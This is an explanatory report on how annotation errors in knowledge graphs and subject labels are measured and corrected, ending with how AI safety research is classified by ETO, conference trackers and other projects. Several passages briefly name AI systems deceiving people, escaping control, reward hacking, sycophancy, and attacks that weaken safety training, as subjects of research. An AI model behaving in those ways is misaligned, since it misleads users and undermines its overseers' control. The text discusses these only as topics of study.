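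The 2.4% anomaly rate mentioned earlier comes from an audit of the 6,014 triples that DualGraph extracted in its first round on 100 research tasks. Of these, 1.48% were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it, 0.65% had no basis in it, and 0.27% subtly distorted the direction or meaning of a relation. About 144 triples were anomalous in total, but only seven, or 0.12% of all those audited, were used to guide a search before DualGraph corrected them.

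In one case, the graph contained a triple in which poor media portrayals of LGBTQ+ people worsened legal barriers for transgender people. DualGraph later found evidence that the causation ran the other way and corrected the triple. The assistant can make such corrections because it keeps looking for evidence about the same relations, whereas an assistant that builds its graph once and then only reads it would keep the error.

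The 0.12% figure may not show that the correction process works well. About 5% of the anomalous triples drove a search before correction, but the paper does not give the share for correct triples. If that share was also about 5%, the low figure would show only that few triples drive searches. The audit also covers only the first round.

It may also miss indirect effects. DualGraph divides its graph into communities and looks for gaps between them, so a wrong link or a duplicate node could change which searches it runs without appearing in any of them. A missing link between two known nodes is less of a problem for DualGraph than for other systems, because it may treat the missing link as a gap and search for evidence. It can't find this kind of gap if one of the nodes is missing from the graph.

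Despite these errors, the graph seems to have been useful. With GPT-5, DualGraph's reports scored 53.1 on a test of report quality, compared with 51.2 without the graph. The improvement is modest, and the version with the graph also used more searches and computing.

### General knowledge and scholarly data

None of these experiments tested errors in a scholarly graph such as OpenAlex. The studies by Ma, Amamou, Wu, Zhuang and their colleagues all used general-knowledge questions. Wu's study also used questions about medicine and novels, and Zhuang's added only the medical ones. Cai and O'Connor used social registers. DualGraph's audit involved difficult research tasks in 22 fields, but its evidence came from the open web.

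The closest evidence from scholarly data is the test that gave ResearchAgent random entities instead of selected ones. The scores for its ideas fell only slightly, but ideas can't be checked against a reference answer. A factual question about a paper's authors or results is a stricter test, and the general-knowledge experiments are probably a better guide to such questions.

Errors could be more common in scholarly graphs than in these tests, because linkers do much worse on science abstracts than on news. But errors could do less harm in some parts of these graphs, because DOIs and other shared identifiers make many links between papers dependable.

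Losses in these experiments were large when a system followed a poor graph without checking it or when a model had only false information to work from, and small when the system could also read the source text. An assistant that reads the papers a graph suggests is closer to the systems with small losses, while one that counts papers by topic or maps a field is closer to those with large losses.

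## Finding, correcting and allowing for annotation errors

Checking a few hundred triples is usually enough to estimate a graph's accuracy, even if the graph contains billions. Repairing the graph takes far more work, but people who only need a count or a trend can often correct that result without repairing individual labels.

### Estimating accuracy from a random sample

Suppose someone draws 140 triples at random, checks each one and finds 126 correct. The estimated accuracy is 90%. The usual 95% margin of error, with *p* for the share correct in the sample and *n* for the number checked, is:

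margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives a margin of 5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 85% to 95%. The formula does not include the graph's size. In simulations reported in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, Marchesin and Silvello (2024) needed an average of 116 checks to reach a five-point margin on a graph of 1,860 triples, and 131 on one with over 100 million. Both graphs were about 90% accurate.

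The formula fails for very accurate graphs. If the first 30 triples are all correct, it gives a margin of error of zero, as though the graph certainly had no errors. Marchesin and Silvello tested this on a sample of YAGO, a general-knowledge graph, in which 99% of triples are correct. The supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 20% of the time. A sample of 30 triples from such a graph has a 74% chance of containing no errors.

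They recommend the Wilson interval instead, where *z* is 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100% for 30 correct triples out of 30, and from 84% to 94% for 126 out of 140.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. People often misread it as meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside that particular interval. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, prefer credible intervals, which do have that meaning. These combine the sample with a prior, an assumption about which accuracies are plausible before anyone checks a triple. If every accuracy is equally plausible beforehand, 126 correct triples out of 140 again give a range of about 84% to 94%. Their program tries several priors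 and stops when one gives a narrow enough interval. This reduced annotation costs by up to 47% when they required high precision.

### Sampling in clusters and groups

Part of the time spent checking a triple goes to working out which entity it is about. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, give the example of the name Michael Jordan, which could refer to the basketball player or the computer scientist. In their tests on a graph about films, identifying an entity took about 45 seconds and checking each fact about it took 25.

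Cluster sampling saves time by having annotators check several triples about the same entity. A program selects entities with probability proportional to their number of triples, then draws a few triples from each. Annotators needed 3.5 hours to check 174 triples about 174 entities, but only 1.4 hours to check 178 triples about 24 entities. Both samples gave a margin of error just under five percentage points.

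The disadvantage is that triples about one entity are often right or wrong together, so each extra one adds less information. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of triples checked per entity and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With five triples per entity and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 300 checked triples give as much information as 100 chosen at random. A confidence interval that ignores this correlation will be too narrow. The correlation could be high in a scholarly graph, since linkers tend to repeat their mistakes.

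*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) applied cluster sampling to entity links in PubMed abstracts about the gut and the brain. Links were grouped by phrase, so that an annotator saw several uses of one phrase in a row. Checking a link took 13 seconds if the phrase was the same as the last one and 25 seconds if it was new. Annotators checked 2,749 of the 11,184 links, which gave an estimated accuracy of 91.5%, with a margin of 4.7 points. Experts had already marked the phrases, so this figure doesn't account for phrases that a linker would have missed.

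Martinelli and colleagues report that their method took 29% less time than random sampling, but they compared the two at the same number of links rather than the same margin of error. By the standard formula, about 130 random links would give a margin of 4.7 points. Checking them at 25 seconds each would take less than an hour, compared with the 13 hours the annotators spent. The larger sample did allow a rough comparison between types of entity. Links for bacteria and microbiomes were 98% correct, and those for chemicals and genes were 85% correct.

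In stratified sampling, the annotator divides the graph into groups, samples each group and weights the results by group size. When a graph grows, the annotator can reuse the estimate for the old triples and check only a sample of the new ones. If 9 million old triples are 90% accurate and 1 million new ones are 80% accurate, the whole graph is 89% accurate. Gao and colleagues reduced the work of repeated evaluations by up to 80% with methods that reuse earlier checks. But they considered only graphs that gain triples. When OpenAlex replaced its topic assignments in October 2026, samples of the old assignments could no longer be used to estimate the accuracy of the current ones.

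Grouping saves the most work when the groups differ widely in accuracy. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) had four language models vote on whether each triple was correct, then grouped entities by their average vote. People then checked a sample from every group. The table gives the average number of triples they had to check to reach a five-point margin of error.

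| Graph | Cluster sampling alone | Groups based on model votes | Ideal groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NELL (sports facts) | 116 | 54 | 42 |
| DBpedia (general knowledge) | 224 | 195 | 46 |
| FactBench (facts with artificial errors) | 252 | 200 | 102 |

The models' votes affect only how many triples people must check, because the final estimate uses human judgments alone. This matters because the votes were often wrong. DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 47% of the DBpedia triples as correct, although 85% were. All four models are now old and had to answer from memory, so a current model with access to sources would probably do better.

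Like most of the audits described earlier, these samples cannot reveal missing triples. To estimate the recall of a topic label, someone must also check papers without it. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes a suitable method for a similar problem, finding harmful comments that moderators have missed. A classifier sorts the visible comments into groups, and people check a random sample from each, concentrating on the groups where the answer is least certain. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

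### Correcting a count

If a labeller's error rates are known, a simple formula can correct the number of papers it labels. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that the labeller correctly rejects. The share of papers that receive the label is then:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

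true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The hypothetical labeller described earlier had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and labelled 6.7% of the collection. Correcting for these error rates gives 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%, which is the true share.

For a rare subject, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. Using 0.96 instead of 0.95 would raise it from 2% to 3.1%, while 0.94 would lower it to 0.8% and 0.93 would make it negative. An error in sensitivity matters much less, since using 0.80 instead of 0.90 would raise the estimate only to 2.3%. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point requires checking about 1,800 irrelevant papers, so a small test set may be of little use for correcting a count.

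Error rates from another collection can make the estimate worse than no correction at all. For example, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 52% of the correct triples from DBpedia and rejected 82% of the false ones. With these rates, the formula corrects its estimate of the share of correct triples from 47% to the true 85%. On NELL, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 82% of the correct triples and rejected 65% of the false ones. With the NELL rates, the formula would change the DBpedia estimate from 47% to 26%.

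Topic labels have the same problem. A classifier for cancer research might reject nearly every irrelevant paper in a physics collection but wrongly accept many irrelevant papers on cell biology. Its specificity therefore depends on which irrelevant papers the collection contains. Error rates also change over time, as vocabulary changes or a database's operators replace its software. A chart of papers per year needs separate error rates for periods in which the labels or the literature differ substantially, because a change in the labeller can otherwise look like growth in the subject.

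### Combining machine labels with human ones

Researchers can check a random sample of the collection they are studying instead of relying on error rates measured elsewhere. The machine labels on the remaining papers can also help them estimate the share of relevant papers. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found that estimates of image-recognition models' accuracy were generally more precise when they also used predictions for the unlabelled data.

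Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one method for doing this. It starts with the average machine label for the whole collection and adds the average difference between human and machine labels in the checked sample. For instance, if the machine labels 6.7% of all papers as relevant but overstates the share by 4.7 points in the sample, the estimate is 2%. A later version gives the machine labels a weight λ:

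estimate = human share in sample + λ × (machine share in collection − machine share in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the machine labels. The choice of λ matters for rare subjects. The table gives approximate 95% margins for the same hypothetical labeller on a very large collection in which 2% of papers are relevant, with people checking 1,000 papers in each case.

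| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Human labels only | ±0.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (λ = 0.27) | ±0.8 |
| 500 labelled and 500 unlabelled papers, checked separately | ±0.5 |

The original method does worse than human labels alone because the labeller makes mistakes on 5.1% of papers, while only 2% are relevant. The best weight gives a small improvement. Stratified sampling helps much more because it puts half the effort into the labelled papers, which contain most of the relevant ones. But the 500 unlabelled papers would include only about one relevant paper on average, so the ±0.5 is rough. A sample that included none would give a misleadingly narrow interval, much like the 30 correct triples.

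Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, is closely related. It calculates a corrected label for every paper, which researchers can then use in other analyses, such as a regression testing whether papers on a subject receive more citations. For an unchecked paper, the corrected label is just the machine label. For a checked one, it is:

corrected label = machine label + (human label − machine label) / π

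Here π is the probability that the paper was chosen for checking. Suppose π is 0.1, and the machine labels a paper as relevant (1) but a person decides it is not (0). The corrected label is 1 − 1/0.1, or −9. This value makes no sense for a single paper, but the paper stands for about nine unchecked papers with the same error. Their labels add up to 9, so the total for all ten is zero, the correct number of relevant papers among them.

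Both methods work even if the machine labels are poor, because researchers use the checked sample to measure the labels' errors. They must choose the sample at random from the collection they are studying, and for design-based supervised learning they must know each paper's chance of selection, which cannot be zero. Checking only low-confidence labels, or only papers a curator considers important, breaks these conditions because the other papers cannot be selected. If researchers train the labeller on some of the checked papers, they need to measure its errors on others. The sample must also be large enough for the confidence interval to be reliable.

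Methods that correct a count or a trend by comparing software labels with human labels need the human labels to be correct. If annotators make the same mistake as the software, the difference between their labels is zero and the error remains. These methods also leave the wrong labels in the database, so a research assistant that filters by topic will still miss the same papers.

### Merging duplicates and removing doubtful triples

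*Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents DEG-RAG, a system for repairing graphs that language models have extracted from text. Such a graph might have separate entries for "LLM", "LLMs", "Large Language Models" and the Spanish "modelos de lenguaje grandes".

DEG-RAG first divides the entities into blocks of similar ones, so it doesn't have to compare every pair. Within each block, it compares numerical representations of the entities and groups the closest matches. It then keeps one entity from each group and transfers the others' descriptions and relations to it. Finally, a language model scores each triple from 0 to 1, and DEG-RAG removes those below 0.2.

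Zheng and colleagues set the program to remove 40% of the entities in each graph, so that figure is not an estimate of how many were duplicates. The number of relations fell by 26% to 62%. They tested four retrieval systems on four collections of text. A language model compared answers from the original and cleaned graphs and chose those from the cleaned graph in 50% to 58% of cases.

With only 125 questions per collection, even the largest of these gains could be due to chance. But the cleaned graph won 15 of the 16 comparisons and tied the other, which is better evidence of a small benefit, although the comparisons were not independent because they shared questions. The judge rated how comprehensive, varied and helpful the answers were, but not whether they were true, so an answer could become less accurate and still win.

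This may also explain why removing up to 70% of the entities did no visible harm on two of the collections. But some merges would matter to a researcher. In a computer science graph, DEG-RAG merged "Naive Bayes Model" and "Support Vector Machine Model" into "Decision Tree", although these are three different methods. An assistant asked which one performed best could no longer tell their results apart.

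The filter for doubtful triples also seems to have removed correct ones. The judging model is given only the triple, without the source text, and is instructed to judge whether it belongs to commonsense knowledge. It rejected a triple stating that Michael Scott was involved in a lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because it confused him with a character in the television comedy *The Office*. It also rejected "Turtle" as a borrower in a financial agreement because turtles do not borrow money. Turtle was probably a company or person, since the relation described it as one of the entities that the agreement classified as borrowers. Such a filter is especially unsuitable for research, where a new finding may contradict what the model has learned.

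Zheng and colleagues also argue that a graph has no advantage over plain text retrieval unless someone merges its duplicate nodes. Each triple comes from one passage. If an entity has a separate node for every passage that mentions it, no path connects those passages, and a search can return only facts that were already together in the text. They describe this as an intuitive argument, not a formal proof.

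The argument is convincing for a graph with no merging at all, at least for questions that require several passages. But the systems Zheng and colleagues tested already merge entities with the same name, which connects many passages. The argument therefore supports some merging, but not removing 40% of entities. It also doesn't account for false merges, which create paths between unrelated passages. An alternative is to keep both entries and link them as synonyms. This often scored lower than merging in the same tests, but it is much easier to undo.

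### Comparing safeguards

Research assistants can also use an imperfect graph more cautiously. The table compares four ways of reducing the harm from errors.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Correct annotations with low scores | Confident mistakes and missing annotations |
| Agreement between graphs | Findings that only one graph contains | Mistakes that the graphs share |
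| Stored source sentences | Storage, and time to reread them | Statements that nobody extracted, and context outside the sentence |
| Human curation | Staff time | Errors in records that nobody reviews |

A score threshold takes the least work of these methods if the graph already has scores. OpenAlex has calibrated its topic scores, but many tools' scores are not probabilities. Guo and Wei (2026) warn in *From OCR to Analysis* that scores from different tools may not be comparable, so a threshold of 0.7 could be strict for one program and lenient for another. They studied historical texts in which software had corrected scanning errors. Accepting only corrections with a score of at least 0.7 changed fewer of the names extracted from the texts than accepting every correction. This is evidence that the threshold made the extracted names more stable, but not that it made them more accurate,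 because rejecting every correction would have changed none of them.

Requiring two labellers to agree can greatly improve precision when their errors are independent. If a second labeller had the same error rates as the hypothetical one but made its mistakes independently, requiring agreement would raise precision from 27% to 87% and lower recall from 90% to 81%. If the two made exactly the same mistakes, precision would stay at 27%.

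In real graphs, sources share some of their errors, so agreement between them is only partial evidence that a label is right. OpenAlex and SemOpenAlex would agree on an old concept label because one copied it from the other, so their agreement is no evidence that the label is right. The four models in Marchesin and colleagues' study made partly different mistakes, so their agreement is more informative. Even so, the groups based on their votes explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy between DBpedia entities, compared with 39% on FactBench. Artificial errors are often easier to spot than real ones, so a test that uses them may exaggerate the benefit of agreement.

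A stored source sentence lets an assistant check a triple before relying on it. For Michael Scott, the sentence might have shown that he was a real defendant. Guo and Wei also recommend recording changes to the text. In their example, software reads a name as "Madifon" and a model corrects it to "Madison" with a confidence of 0.74. If the record includes the original reading, the score and the fact that no person has approved the change, a later user can trace an entity link back to that correction.

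Rereading helps most with reversed relations and missing qualifiers, which are often visible in the sentence itself. It is less reliable for coreference errors because the assistant may need the whole passage, which takes longer to read and may not be available under the publisher's licence. CS-RAG's fallback to the original text, described earlier, similarly took extra time.

Human curators can use the full paper and their knowledge of the field, but they can check only a tiny part of a large graph. At 25 seconds per triple, checking the 26.4 billion triples in SemOpenAlex once would take about 100,000 people working full-time for a year. Marchesin and colleagues assume a price of $5.71 for each expert judgment and three judgments per triple, or about $17 per triple. At that price, measuring accuracy on a sample of 200 triples is affordable, at about $3,400, but correcting a whole graph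 is not.

Curators can achieve more by correcting errors that affect many records. In the archaeological graph described earlier, undoing one false merge would remove a virus entry from 59 records. Martinelli and colleagues' grouping by phrase lets an annotator correct every link for a phrase at once. This works well for an unambiguous name, but for a word with several meanings, such as "culture", it could replace one set of wrong links with another.

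## Annotation of AI safety research

All of these corrections depend on people who can tell whether a label is right. In AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, people often disagree about which labels are right. Some researchers use the term "AI safety" only for work on very capable systems that might deceive people or escape their control. Others also use it for work on biased hiring software and image classifiers that fail in fog.

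### Why the field is hard to label

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, labels AI safety papers across the scientific literature. When it started, ETO found no authoritative journal of AI safety, no single category for it in the main repositories and no accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham et al., 2024) gives a more general reason for the difficulty, which is that most subject schemes follow traditional disciplines, whereas AI research cuts across them and changes quickly.

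The vocabulary is also ambiguous. "Alignment" can mean making an AI system's goals match human intentions, but geneticists align DNA sequences and translation researchers align words in two languages. "Control" and "safety" have older meanings in engineering and medicine. A keyword search will therefore return irrelevant papers. It will also miss safety papers that describe a familiar problem in new words.

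People don't apply the label consistently either. ETO had two people independently label 256 articles, and they agreed on 75% of them. If both marked the same share as relevant, Cohen's kappa was at most 0.5, because chance alone would produce agreement on at least half of the articles.

*From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) measured agreement between a person and each of two language models in sorting 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language processing into six overlapping categories. Kappa was lowest for "machine ethics and safety", at 0.53 with one model and 0.51 with the other. For privacy, it was 0.88 with both. Gupta and colleagues attribute the low agreement to overlapping subjects, since a paper on attacks that weaken a model's safety training could be about safety, robustness or both. Only 20 papers were in the safety category, so its kappa values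 are rough.

Researchers also publish much of this work outside journals and conferences, often as blog posts or as reports on an organisation's website, which a scholarly graph may not include. Some of it is important to later research. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) takes several of its tests for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) from a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site.

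### The Emerging Technology Observatory's classifier

ETO deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with minimal harmful side effects. The definition includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias as well as alignment with human values. It generally leaves out research agendas, studies of the field itself and most work on privacy. Public policy papers are also less likely to qualify, even if they discuss AI safety.

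ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, a private collection of over 280 million articles, explains how ETO turned this definition into a classifier. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. They wrote or selected 83 simple rules for guessing the label. Of these, 69 matched words, text patterns or dates, and 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on a development set.

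Software combined the rules' outputs into provisional labels for a larger set of articles, and ETO trained the final classifier on those labels. This method needs far fewer human labels than training on hand-labelled articles alone, but the classifier can learn the rules' errors. The classifier had a precision of 73.1%, a recall of 79.8% and an F1 of 76.3% on a validation set.

ETO calculated these scores on an unusual mixture of papers. It also reports an F1 of 82.5% when it averages the scores for relevant and irrelevant papers. Together, the four figures imply that about 31% of the validation papers were relevant and that the classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the irrelevant ones. But in the full collection, the classifier labels only about 2% of AI papers as safety research, so it must wrongly accept far fewer than 13% of ordinary AI papers. The validation set probably contained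 many borderline cases, since ETO took some of the articles from safety-related conferences and workshops.

The classifier's precision on the full collection is therefore unknown. If it wrongly accepted 1% of AI papers unrelated to safety, about half of its safety labels would be wrong, compared with about one in eight if it wrongly accepted 0.25%. ETO acknowledges that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and calls its counts estimates.

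ETO also publishes its labels as a free overlay for OpenAlex and updates the overlay monthly. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the overlay, the AI safety field can be true, false or blank. A blank means that another classifier did not identify the work as AI research, so the safety classifier was never run on it. As with missing MeSH labels, a program that treats a blank as "no" will make errors.

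### How recall falls across two stages

A paper needs to pass both classifiers to get the safety label. ETO trained the AI classifier on preprints from arXiv, where authors choose subject categories and editors check them. A preprint counted as AI in the training data if it was in the category for AI, language, vision, machine learning, multi-agent systems or robotics. The AI classifier runs only on works from 2010 onwards with an English title or abstract.

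Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, measured its recall as 87% on arXiv preprints and 81% on papers from leading AI conferences. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*, found only 73% of the papers in another test on 13 conferences. If safety papers are as likely to pass as other AI papers, the combined recall is the product of the two classifiers' recall:

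| Test of the AI classifier | Recall, AI classifier | Recall, safety classifier | Combined recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| arXiv preprints | 87% | 79.8% | 69% |
| Leading AI conferences, 2023 test | 81% | 79.8% | 65% |
| 13 AI conferences, 2024 test | 73% | 79.8% | 58% |

The true figure could be higher. ETO also counts a paper as AI if separate classifiers identify it as research on language, vision or robotics, which should recover some papers the AI classifier misses. Safety research on language models may also be easier than average for the AI classifier to detect, because it found 93% of the papers from EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

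The classifier probably finds a smaller share of other safety research. It found only 21% of the papers from a conference about the web, though some of those papers may not be about AI. Schoeberl and colleagues list a 2011 paper on releasing data privately and a 2014 paper on selection bias among the papers it missed. The classifier could also miss papers on how people use or regulate AI, since they may contain little of the technical vocabulary in the training data.

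Suppose the collection contains 1,000 papers that meet ETO's definition, and the 81% figure applies to them. The AI classifier rejects 190 of them, and the safety classifier rejects another 164, leaving 646. At a precision of 73.1%, 238 irrelevant papers would also have the label, for a total of 884. The count is only 12% too low because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, but someone using the label to find papers would miss more than a third of the relevant ones.

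### Counts from conference papers

A tracker published in 2026 used an open language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to identify safety research at three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Based on titles and abstracts, it classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 (4.2%) as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

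The tracker's definition is narrower than ETO's and focuses on advanced AI systems and misalignment. The tracker has separate classes for truthfulness, for reliability and explainability, and for ethics and fairness. A paper on a biased credit-scoring program would normally count as safety research for ETO but as ethics for the tracker.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied a similar method and a similarly narrow definition to 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The table compares the results with two estimates from ETO.

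| Collection | Period | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI research with English titles or abstracts | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | about 2% |
| The same, updated | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Three machine-learning conferences | 2019–2023 | 215 of 22,661 | 0.9% |
| Three machine-learning conferences | 2020–2025 | 1,320 of 41,114 | 3.2% |
| Ten AI, language and ethics conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 of 69,290 | 3.1% |

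ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives the estimate for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* updates it. For roughly the same years, ETO's share is about twice the tracker's. Possible reasons are different definitions of AI safety, different collections of papers, and classification errors.

Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap, since ETO's definition includes several large subjects that the tracker puts elsewhere. The tracker and Silva's study support this explanation because they use similar definitions and report nearly the same shares for 2020 to 2025, even though Silva included seven other conferences. But the two results are not independent, since more than half of Silva's papers come from the tracker's three conferences.

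The collections are also very different. ETO's figures imply about 1.5 million AI papers from 2017 to 2022, compared with the tracker's 22,661 from 2019 to 2023. Safety research could be more or less common at selective conferences than elsewhere. The total number of AI papers also depends on the method used to identify them. Schoeberl and colleagues compared four methods, which each found between 1.7 million and 2.7 million AI papers. Together, the methods selected about 5 million different papers, of which only about 595,000 were selected by all four.

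Correcting for the safety classifier's errors could widen or narrow the gap. If the classifier has a recall of 80% and accepts no irrelevant papers, a labelled share of 2% means a true share of 2.5%. If it has the same recall but accepts 1% of irrelevant papers, the true share is only about 1.3%, much closer to the tracker's 0.9%. The tracker's developers published the model's reasoning for each paper but no precision or recall, so the tracker's errors could also affect the gap.

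Researchers could separate these effects by looking up the tracker's papers in ETO's overlay. Comparing the share of those papers that ETO labels as safety research with the share for all AI research would show the effect of the collection. People could then label a random sample of the papers under both definitions. Differences between the two sets of human labels would show the effect of the definition, and differences between human and machine labels would show the errors.

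### A database labelled by Claude

Another project from 2026 was meant to help people and AI assistants find papers, not to measure the field. Its developer first had Claude, Anthropic's language model, search for AI safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers. A program then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these. Claude read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about safety, summarised them and tagged them by subject. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

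This method can find a paper that never uses the word "safety", but it depends heavily on the starting list. A paper on a subject the list doesn't cover may cite fewer than three of the 350 and never be passed to Claude. The method is also more likely to miss older papers because they cannot cite later work, and the developer expects the database to be missing papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular.

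Blog posts and other work outside arXiv are also underrepresented. When the developer announced the database, readers pointed out that it contained nothing from Distill, an online journal known for research on the inner workings of neural networks. It also lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, a site for similar research by Anthropic. The developer has not published an error rate for Claude's decisions. Claude's accuracy on the papers it read would be a poor measure of the database's recall, because it would not account for missing work like this.

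### A graph of attacks and defences

Some safety graphs record papers' findings as well as their topics. *A domain-specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security threats and defenses* (2026) describes a graph built from 780 papers on attacks against AI models and ways to prevent them. The software extracts triples such as "defence – mitigates – attack", using a fixed list of entity types and relations. It accepts a triple only if it can attach a supporting quotation from the paper.

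If one paper reports that a defence stops an attack and another reports that the attack bypasses it, the graph keeps both triples with their quotations. An assistant can then see the disagreement and check the sources. Keeping both is especially useful in security, where researchers often break a defence soon after someone publishes it.

Experts judged 600 candidate triples, and the software had a precision of 92% and an F1 of 84% on them. These figures imply a recall of about 77%. The candidates came from a pool of extracted triples, so this recall probably doesn't count statements that every system missed.

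Missing triples make it harder to use the graph to identify attacks that lack a good defence, which is one of its main uses. The graph contains at least one verified, undisputed defence for 73% of attacks. The other 27% are not necessarily gaps for researchers to fill, because the software may have missed published defences for some of them. In a simplified case where every attack had exactly one published defence and the software missed 23% of the triples, about 23% of attacks would appear to have no defence. In practice, many attacks have several defences and some have none.

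The graph was less successful at recommending defences. In a test, it ranked the correct defence first for 39% of attacks, compared with about 19% for the best text-only method. Most of its top recommendations were therefore wrong, although each came with quotations for checking it.

### What an assistant would miss

No published study has measured how errors in AI safety labels affect literature reviews, novelty checks or funding decisions, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how the labels work. The table shows what ETO's overlay would probably contain for several kinds of work.

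| Work | Likely safety label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A study of bias in credit scoring | True | The definition includes unwanted bias |
| A method for training AI on private data | False | The definition leaves out most privacy research |
| An agenda for research on deceptive AI | False | The definition leaves out research agendas |
| A safety paper published only in Chinese | Blank | The classifiers need an English title or abstract |
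| A paper on AI regulation that the AI classifier rejects | Blank | The safety classifier never examines it |
| A blog post that is missing from OpenAlex | No record | There is nothing to label |

**Literature reviews.** If an assistant read only papers with a "true" label, it would miss some kinds of paper more often than others. Most of ETO's rules depend on particular words or dates, so the classifier may be worse at recognising new subjects that use new terms. A review could then describe the established parts of the field well and omit the newest ones.

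The definition can also affect a review's conclusions. Silva found that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none made it central. But Silva's instructions gave each paper a single class and placed discrimination under ethics. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore normally not count as safety research, though many such papers would under ETO's definition. Silva calls the definitions the study's main design decision. Another result depends less on them. Of the 254 papers about race in the whole collection, only three described racial harm in terms of safety.

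Following links from the labelled papers may not find the missing ones. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg (2025) analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics and found that the two groups were largely separate, with 83.1% homophily (the tendency to form links within one's own group). An assistant that started from safety papers and followed connections between authors would therefore reach relatively few ethics papers, even on subjects that concern both groups.

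An assistant that checks whether an idea is new by searching only labelled papers can miss earlier work. If the labels have a recall of 65% and only one earlier paper contains the idea, the assistant has at least a 35% chance of missing that paper. If three earlier papers contain it and the labelling errors are independent, the chance of missing all three would be about 4%. In practice the chance would be higher, because papers on the same new idea tend to use the same unfamiliar terms. If the idea first appeared in a blog post that OpenAlex doesn't include, the assistant would miss the post however accurate the labels were.

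**Funding decisions.** Someone deciding whether AI safety is neglected could cite 0.9%, 2% or 8.3% as its share of research, depending on the definition, the collection and the year. Shares for smaller subjects are even less reliable. The tracker found only nine papers on control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be trying to cause harm, but it excludes preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears. A funder who concludes from this count that almost nobody works on control might pay for work that others have already done.

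Growth rates and national comparisons have similar problems. ETO reports that safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. Some of its labelling rules used publication dates, so the classifier may have learned to label recent papers as safety research partly because they are recent. The tracker also shows rapid growth, so the trend is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. ETO also reports that 30% of safety articles had American authors and 12% had Chinese ones. It warns that these figures exclude articles published only in Chinese, so a funder should not use them to judge how much safety research China produces.

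### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents now do some alignment research, but the best-known example does not appear to use these labels. Chen and colleagues built a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten problems in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Before the experiments, four other agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched the web, read papers and wrote a shared survey of existing methods. Chen and colleagues mention no scholarly graph or subject labels in this process.

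An error in OpenAlex would therefore affect these agents only if it changed what they found on the web. Web search also lets them find work published outside journals and conferences. One entry in the survey, for example, cites two preprints and an article from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

The survey seems to help the agents. In a test on sycophancy, they closed 29.4% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score with the survey, and 20.7% without it. Removing internet access did not detectably hurt their performance. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance.

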